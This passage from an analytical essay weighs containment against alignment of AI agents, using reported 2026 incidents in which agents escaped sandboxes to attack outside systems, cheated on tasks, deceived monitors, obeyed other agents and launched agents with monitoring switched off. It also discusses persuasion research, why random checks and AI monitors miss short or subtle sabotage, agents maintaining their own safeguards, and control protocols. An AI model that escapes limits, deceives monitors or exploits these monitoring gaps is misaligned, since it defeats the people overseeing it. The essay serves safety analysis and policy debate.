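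The wider reaction was less impressive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained shortly after the announcement that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. This lends some support to an objection a commenter made to Kulveit in 2025, that society would hardly respond to strange incidents and would take notice only when large numbers of people lost their jobs to AI.

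Governments took longer to act. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly including some about safety incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

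California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $3.5 million, which is not much for a company like OpenAI. A court might count very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works, which could cost far more.

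Those changes might well consist mostly of containment. Bonta's central charge is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, though he also complains that the models cheat, disobey instructions and deceive monitors. A company can answer the central charge by building a better environment and watching it more closely. A judge could also check a sandbox more easily than a model's dispositions. Buck Shlegeris saw this advantage in control when outsiders have to enforce it. Kulveit hoped that warning shots would make society do more to align the leading developers, but California's lawsuit suggests that they could instead lead society to demand stronger containment.

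### Whether any developer slowed down

OpenAI paused some training in the summer. It also delayed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that the training had restarted.

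The September pause is the clearest sign that the break-in changed OpenAI's behaviour. In May, the company continued training after agents reached the internet without permission. Four months later, limited access by one model was enough for it to pause training. A single public failure seems to have made OpenAI take a smaller one much more seriously, which supports Kulveit's view of what warning shots can do. It also suggests that containment need not suppress every later warning if people have already had one they believed.

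Reuters linked the restart to a security overhaul. In August, OpenAI had said that it also wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest training run, so security may not have been the only condition. But if pauses usually end once the sandbox is repaired, a containment failure creates pressure to align AI systems only until then.

Anthropic didn't pause. In June, a month before the break-in, it had called for a coordinated and verifiable way for all the leading developers to slow down if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, as The Irish Times (2026) reported. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing its own training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

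In August, the month it raised its own risk rating, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic as "neither is stopping". Anthropic's argument is among the closest any developer came in 2026 to openly citing its safeguards as a reason to keep going. But it isn't a clear case of relying on containment instead of alignment, because Anthropic's risk assessment depends heavily on what its models can't hide and partly on evidence about their dispositions.

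Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to avoid both delays and another scandal. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, some of the pressure on OpenAI came from employees who knew far more about its models than the public did, and who might have objected to a serious incident even if it had stayed inside the company.

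### More containment and more alignment work

OpenAI set out its remedies in a technical report in August. The table sorts the main ones by what they act on.

| Type of work | What went wrong | What OpenAI is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Agents got past the limits of their sandboxes through a shared service | Stronger sandboxes, separate layers of network restrictions, and regular attacks on its own defences by its own models |
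| Monitoring | Monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests | Monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, with staff expected to halt the work if they can't quickly rule out a serious problem |
| Alignment | Agents cheated, persisted with impossible tasks and took orders from other agents | Rewards for stopping safely, training to distrust unauthorised instructions, and set levels of misalignment at which staff must intervene during training |

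The alignment work addresses specific faults that the incident exposed. It would be useful even if the new sandboxes never failed, because an agent that cheats on impossible tasks does poor work wherever it runs. But OpenAI says many of its alignment methods were in development well before July, and that it is now applying them more widely. The break-in probably sped up this work but does not account for all of it.

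Anthropic's response is harder to sort in this way. Its most substantial published work was its investigation, which included replays of its incidents and was largely a study of its models' dispositions. The investigation led Anthropic to conclude that it had been wrong to leave some alignment training out of Mythos 5. A company that cared only about containment could have stopped after finding and correcting the configuration error.

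At both companies, containment failures led to more interest in alignment. That fits the idea that working containment reduces such interest, but it doesn't establish it, since nobody can observe a 2026 in which containment held. OpenAI might have expanded its alignment work that year anyway. It gave two reasons for its August measures, the break-in and Astra's apparent abilities, and the second would have existed even if every sandbox had worked. The closest available comparison is the weeks before the break-in, but they cover only one company, which hadn't understood what it was seeing.

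### The November sandbox result

In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files outside its permitted limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in its outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

This suspicion could account for some of the improvement. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 always behaved well when it suspected a test. If it had suspected a test in half of the scenarios, it would have broken the limits in 6.2% of the others, still far below Mythos 5's 39%. It would have had to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for its disposition to be no better than Mythos 5's. Rates that high are possible, since Astra recognised fabricated responses almost that often in the UK institute's exercises. Anthropic's result is therefore good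 news, but how good depends a great deal on how often the model suspected a test, including when it didn't say so.

The result is more straightforward as evidence about the pressure to align models. Anthropic weakened a sandbox to see what a model would do with the opportunity, and published the result. Such a test provides little information about how well its real sandboxes work, so Anthropic evidently still wanted to know about its models' dispositions for their own sake. But it ran this test a few months after its models had attacked real companies, and it is unknown whether it would still do so after two or three years without an incident.

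### Whether tighter containment was the wrong lesson

After the summer's incidents, one essayist argued that the calls for delayed releases and tighter containment would make the world more dangerous in the long run. The essayist reasoned that disasters are inevitable because AI will keep improving and nobody is likely to solve alignment soon. Early disasters would involve weaker models and probably do less harm, and one or two of them might alert people to the danger. The essayist thought it immoral to lower safety standards deliberately, but wanted people to talk less about containment and more about misalignment and openness inside AI companies.

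The claim that disasters are inevitable has the same weakness as the argument that the rock climber is certain to fail, because a low and falling risk may never add up to certainty. The essay also understates the merits of the response. OpenAI's plan included much alignment work, and the company published its agents' misaligned reasoning in some detail. But the lawsuit and the restart of training after a security overhaul suggest the essay was right about where much of the attention would go.

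The essayist also claimed that it would be much better for a dangerous, misaligned model to be in public use than for a company to keep it tightly controlled for internal research. The break-in supports the worry behind this claim, because an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release drove the attack, and outsiders would have had little chance to notice its faults if it had stayed contained.

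Releasing the model might not have revealed these problems. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when its models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The public would have seen a much better behaved product while the company's researchers worked with something more dangerous. The essayist didn't ask for those protections to be removed before release, which would have exposed the problem but also given anyone a model capable of hacking.

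Greater openness could inform the public with much less harm. Kulveit expects outsiders to ignore contained incidents because companies will describe them vaguely, but a regulator could require full descriptions. It could, for example, have required OpenAI to tell someone outside the company about the forbidden internet access in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. People might still care less about a blocked attempt than a successful one. But several OpenAI employees saw what the agents were doing in May, and an outsider who learned the same facts would have had less reason than they did to let the training continue.

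## What containment does not stop as agents become more capable

In most of the 2026 incidents, agents reached outside systems through gaps in their isolation that developers or testers had overlooked. Developers can close such gaps, but they have to leave some channels open, because a sandbox that let nothing out would be useless. Even if the company with the coding agent repaired every fault in its sandbox, the agent would still produce code and reports that people act on, and the company might even use the agent to maintain the sandbox.

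### Advice that people act on

The more useful an agent is, the more influence it has through its approved output. Suppose that in the first year managers ask the agent about 10 decisions and follow its advice on 5. Three years later they ask about 200 and follow its advice on 190. The agent now affects 38 times as many decisions, although the sandbox is as strong as before. The company wants this influence if the agent is well disposed, but the sandbox doesn't stop a badly disposed agent from giving harmful advice on any of those decisions.

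The danger is greater if AI is good at changing people's minds. Yudkowsky's early box experiments were weak evidence on this because a human played the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested real models in almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had three weeks' notice. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

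| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters were coached by studying what the AI would have written in their place, but they still did much worse than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI also outdid paid persuaders and political consultants.

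The AI seems to be more persuasive than the debaters because it provides more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A developer could therefore make an agent less persuasive by limiting how much it writes, which is a form of containment. This limit would suit a coding agent poorly, because long, detailed output is much of what the company wants from it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

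Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a manager who approves a release the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

The participants were also strangers discussing politics with AIs instructed to persuade them. An engineer reviewing code knows more and can ask for proof, though knowledge helped only a little in the experiments, where the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The researchers mention that a misaligned AI could sway its own auditors, but they didn't test this. Their results are evidence that AIs can persuade people, but don't establish whether any agent is disposed to use that ability on its overseers.

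*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes a trial closer to the company's situation. Each participant had an AI agent that researchers had secretly assigned to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agent's influence requires comparing that figure with how often they would have chosen the option anyway.

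### Work that people cannot check

If nobody can tell an agent's good work from its bad work, the agent doesn't need to persuade anyone to accept the bad work. That work may be a mistake, as in Wentworth's account of plausible but wrong research, or sabotage. A sandbox lets both through because it limits where the agent can act, not what its code or research contains.

Inspection should catch some of this, but Carlsmith describes several obstacles. Checking may require too many resources to do often or take too long to prevent harm. The agent may also be looking for ways around the checks, and people understand little of how it thinks.

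The effect of cost is easy to calculate. If a company checks a random share f of an agent's actions, and a harmful plan takes n actions, the chance that all of them go unchecked is

(1 − f)^n.

If a company checks a random 10% of an agent's actions, a plan that takes 50 steps has only a 0.5% chance of avoiding every check, but one that takes 3 steps has a 73% chance. This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. If they recognise only 30% of them, the chances of escaping detection rise to 22% and 91%. Random checks therefore work well against long plans but are likely to miss a single subtle flaw in important code.

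Developers check far less than 10% of agent activity by hand. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that its most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million records of agent activity a week. AI monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. This is more effective than reading 50 at random, because the monitors are meant to pass on the most suspicious records. But a monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may have the same blind spots, and staff will then never see what it misses.

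Review can also come too late. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Apollo Research proposes testing the whole process by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers, but knows of no published tests of the human reviewers behind them. Companies should run these tests, though the results will probably be too optimistic, because reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention and people can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of.

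### Agents that maintain their own safeguards

Sandboxes, monitors and safety tests are software, and agents now write most of the software at some AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual delegation of AI research and development to agents "handoff". Agents first do the work, then review it, and finally make the decisions. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was getting 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents also build environments for testing other models and summarise the results.

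These figures overstate how much control agents have, since an engineer may direct every step when an agent writes code. A better measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. This share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still set the overall direction and decide which models to release.

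A sandbox protects a company regardless of its agent's dispositions only if the agent can't weaken it. Once agents write and review the sandbox's code, its strength depends partly on their dispositions. If a misaligned agent would leave itself a way out, containment fails whenever alignment does, so it removes none of the risk. Agents can also weaken containment in less dramatic ways than sabotage. For example, OpenAI's agents have already started other agents with monitoring switched off.

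Pistillo and colleagues also describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor, or sabotages the tests that would have exposed the successor's faults. They present this as a risk, not as something that has happened. As an invented example, suppose that each new generation has a 5% chance of becoming misaligned by accident, and that a misaligned generation always passes the fault on. After ten generations, there is about a 40% chance that the current one is misaligned. If the company's researchers independently study each generation's dispositions, and so find and correct half of the inherited cases, the chance levels off at about 9%.

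A developer could keep its safeguards out of this cycle by having people, or older and more trusted models, write and check them, but relying on people slows the work. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they could finish in a fifth of the time if people never had to respond. As agents take over more of the other work, the remaining human checks cause a larger share of the delay, and a company in a race has a stronger reason to remove them. Anthropic is considering whether to reserve certain decisions for people, but hasn't said which.

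### Why no program can check every program

Better software for checking agents would help with all these problems, but it can't be perfect. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The paper defines containment as blocking a program if it would do harm and allowing it otherwise, so perfect containment in this sense would require such a checker.

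The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can always tell which will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would make such a procedure possible:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker that always gives the right answer about whether a program will harm people.
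2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. If T finishes, the new program goes on to cause harm. If T runs forever, it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Ask the checker about the new program. "Harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T, and would do so for any other program. That is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

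The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to show that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that only prints one word will clearly halt. A checker can also get around the theorem by answering "don't know" in some cases. A company that blocks everything its checker can't approve may lose some harmless and useful work, but it needn't let anything harmful through. Real agents also run for a limited time. If the limit is one day, a checker could in principle simulate the whole run, although no computer could simulate how people would react to what the agent writes.

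Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can already prove some restricted programs correct, including programs for scheduling trains. But they don't think those techniques would help with a superintelligence, because it would take in information about the whole world and would have to be free to work on problems such as epidemics. They also accept that people run billions of ordinary programs safely without proof, and say only that it isn't obvious a superintelligence would be safe in practice too, which is a much weaker claim than the one in their title.

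Their proof also assumes that the program can take some harmful action, which a sandbox is meant to prevent. If nothing an agent computed could lead to harm, nobody would need to predict its behaviour. The assumption becomes more reasonable when people act on the agent's output, because bad advice or flawed code can then cause harm even if the agent never escapes the sandbox.

The theorem is no reason to prefer alignment to containment, because a general test for alignment is impossible too. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem similarly rules out a general test for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Always acting as its developers intend would be one such property. Whether they are testing for harm or for alignment, developers therefore have to find good evidence about the particular system they have built.

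### When agents become harder to monitor

Much of that evidence comes from monitoring. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

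A decline in monitorability can look like an improvement in behaviour. Suppose that an agent attempts 20 serious violations in a year and the company's monitors catch 90% of them. The company sees 18 and misses 2. The next year a new agent attempts 40, but the monitors catch only 40%. The company now sees 16 and misses 24. Its managers may conclude that things are getting slightly better, although the agent misbehaves twice as often and twelve times as many violations go unnoticed. (These numbers are also invented.)

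A safety case that rests on monitoring therefore needs a recent estimate of how much the monitors miss. An estimate made for an older model may be badly wrong for its successor, and the monitoring record will not show the error. Anthropic's argument is vulnerable to this error because it depends on the absence of covert capabilities. OpenAI's is too, since the company calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

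Weaker monitoring doesn't defeat every kind of containment. An agent without the password to a database can't delete the database, even if nobody is watching. So Ritika Verma's argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that people can't contain or control what they can't see is too strong. But someone has to know which passwords to withhold, and developers often learn this by watching what agents try to do. If a company stops trusting its monitors, it can restrict access further, but this makes the agent less useful and so strengthens the commercial case for aligning it.

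The decline may also be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. It improved monitoring in three research models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to evade it. If the method works on the most capable models and developers choose to use it, monitoring could remain useful for longer.

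### The planned exit from control

Advocates of control can accept most of this, because they always meant control to be a temporary measure, not a way to contain superintelligence. AIs of roughly human ability should have fewer strategies that people can't detect than a superintelligence would. Carlsmith considers restricting such AIs one of humanity's most promising options, though he warns that even these systems may be far better than people at some things.

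Containment could also remain partly useful against AIs somewhat more capable than people. Suppose, using Carlsmith's model of choice, that an agent values a successful rogue attempt at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on as it is at 60. It will try only if its chance of success is above 60%. Safeguards that reduce the chance from 80% to 50% would deter it, even though they would stop only half of such attempts. But if the agent valued carrying on at only 40, the same safeguards wouldn't deter it. A developer relying on deterrence therefore needs to know something about what its agent wants.

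Carlsmith expects that overseeing stronger systems will require better-than-human judgment, which people would have to build from AIs. Control researchers divide these AIs into trusted and untrusted. An AI is trusted if people can assume that it isn't scheming against their safety efforts, and a very weak model may qualify because it isn't capable enough to scheme. But checking a much stronger model may require more capable helpers, which people could no longer trust on the grounds that they are too weak to scheme.

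The alternative is to have untrusted AIs watch each other. Developers could limit communication between them, or plant bad work to see whether the reviewing AI reports it. These measures make collusion harder, but Carlsmith still thinks the situation looks "pretty rough" when the AIs are superintelligent.

The way to rely less on control is to give more responsibility to AIs that have earned trust, but it is hard to decide what should count as earning it. A clean record in a sandbox is weak evidence, and useful work shows only ability, which a scheming AI might also have. Better tests would help, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently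 failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Passing a test that can't make this distinction gives a developer little reason to trust a model with more responsibility.

Control lets developers do without evidence about an AI's dispositions, but the plan for moving beyond control requires that evidence. Containment therefore postpones the need for alignment. If AIs do good alignment research in the meantime, developers may be much better placed to meet that need later.

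If containment stops being adequate before a company has learned enough about its agents to trust them, the company will have to hold back more powerful agents until it has. The length of that delay depends on when the work begins. Suppose containment will be adequate for two more years and the work would take three. If the company starts now, it will have to hold back more powerful agents for one year. If it waits until containment is no longer adequate, it will have to hold them back for three, probably while its competitors move ahead.

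A company might give its AI agents more power without waiting for evidence that they can be trusted. Pistillo and colleagues describe a process in which a company removes one human check after another because each is slowing it down. Its agents could end up in charge of research without anyone having made the deliberate, evidence-based decision to trust them that advocates of control imagine.
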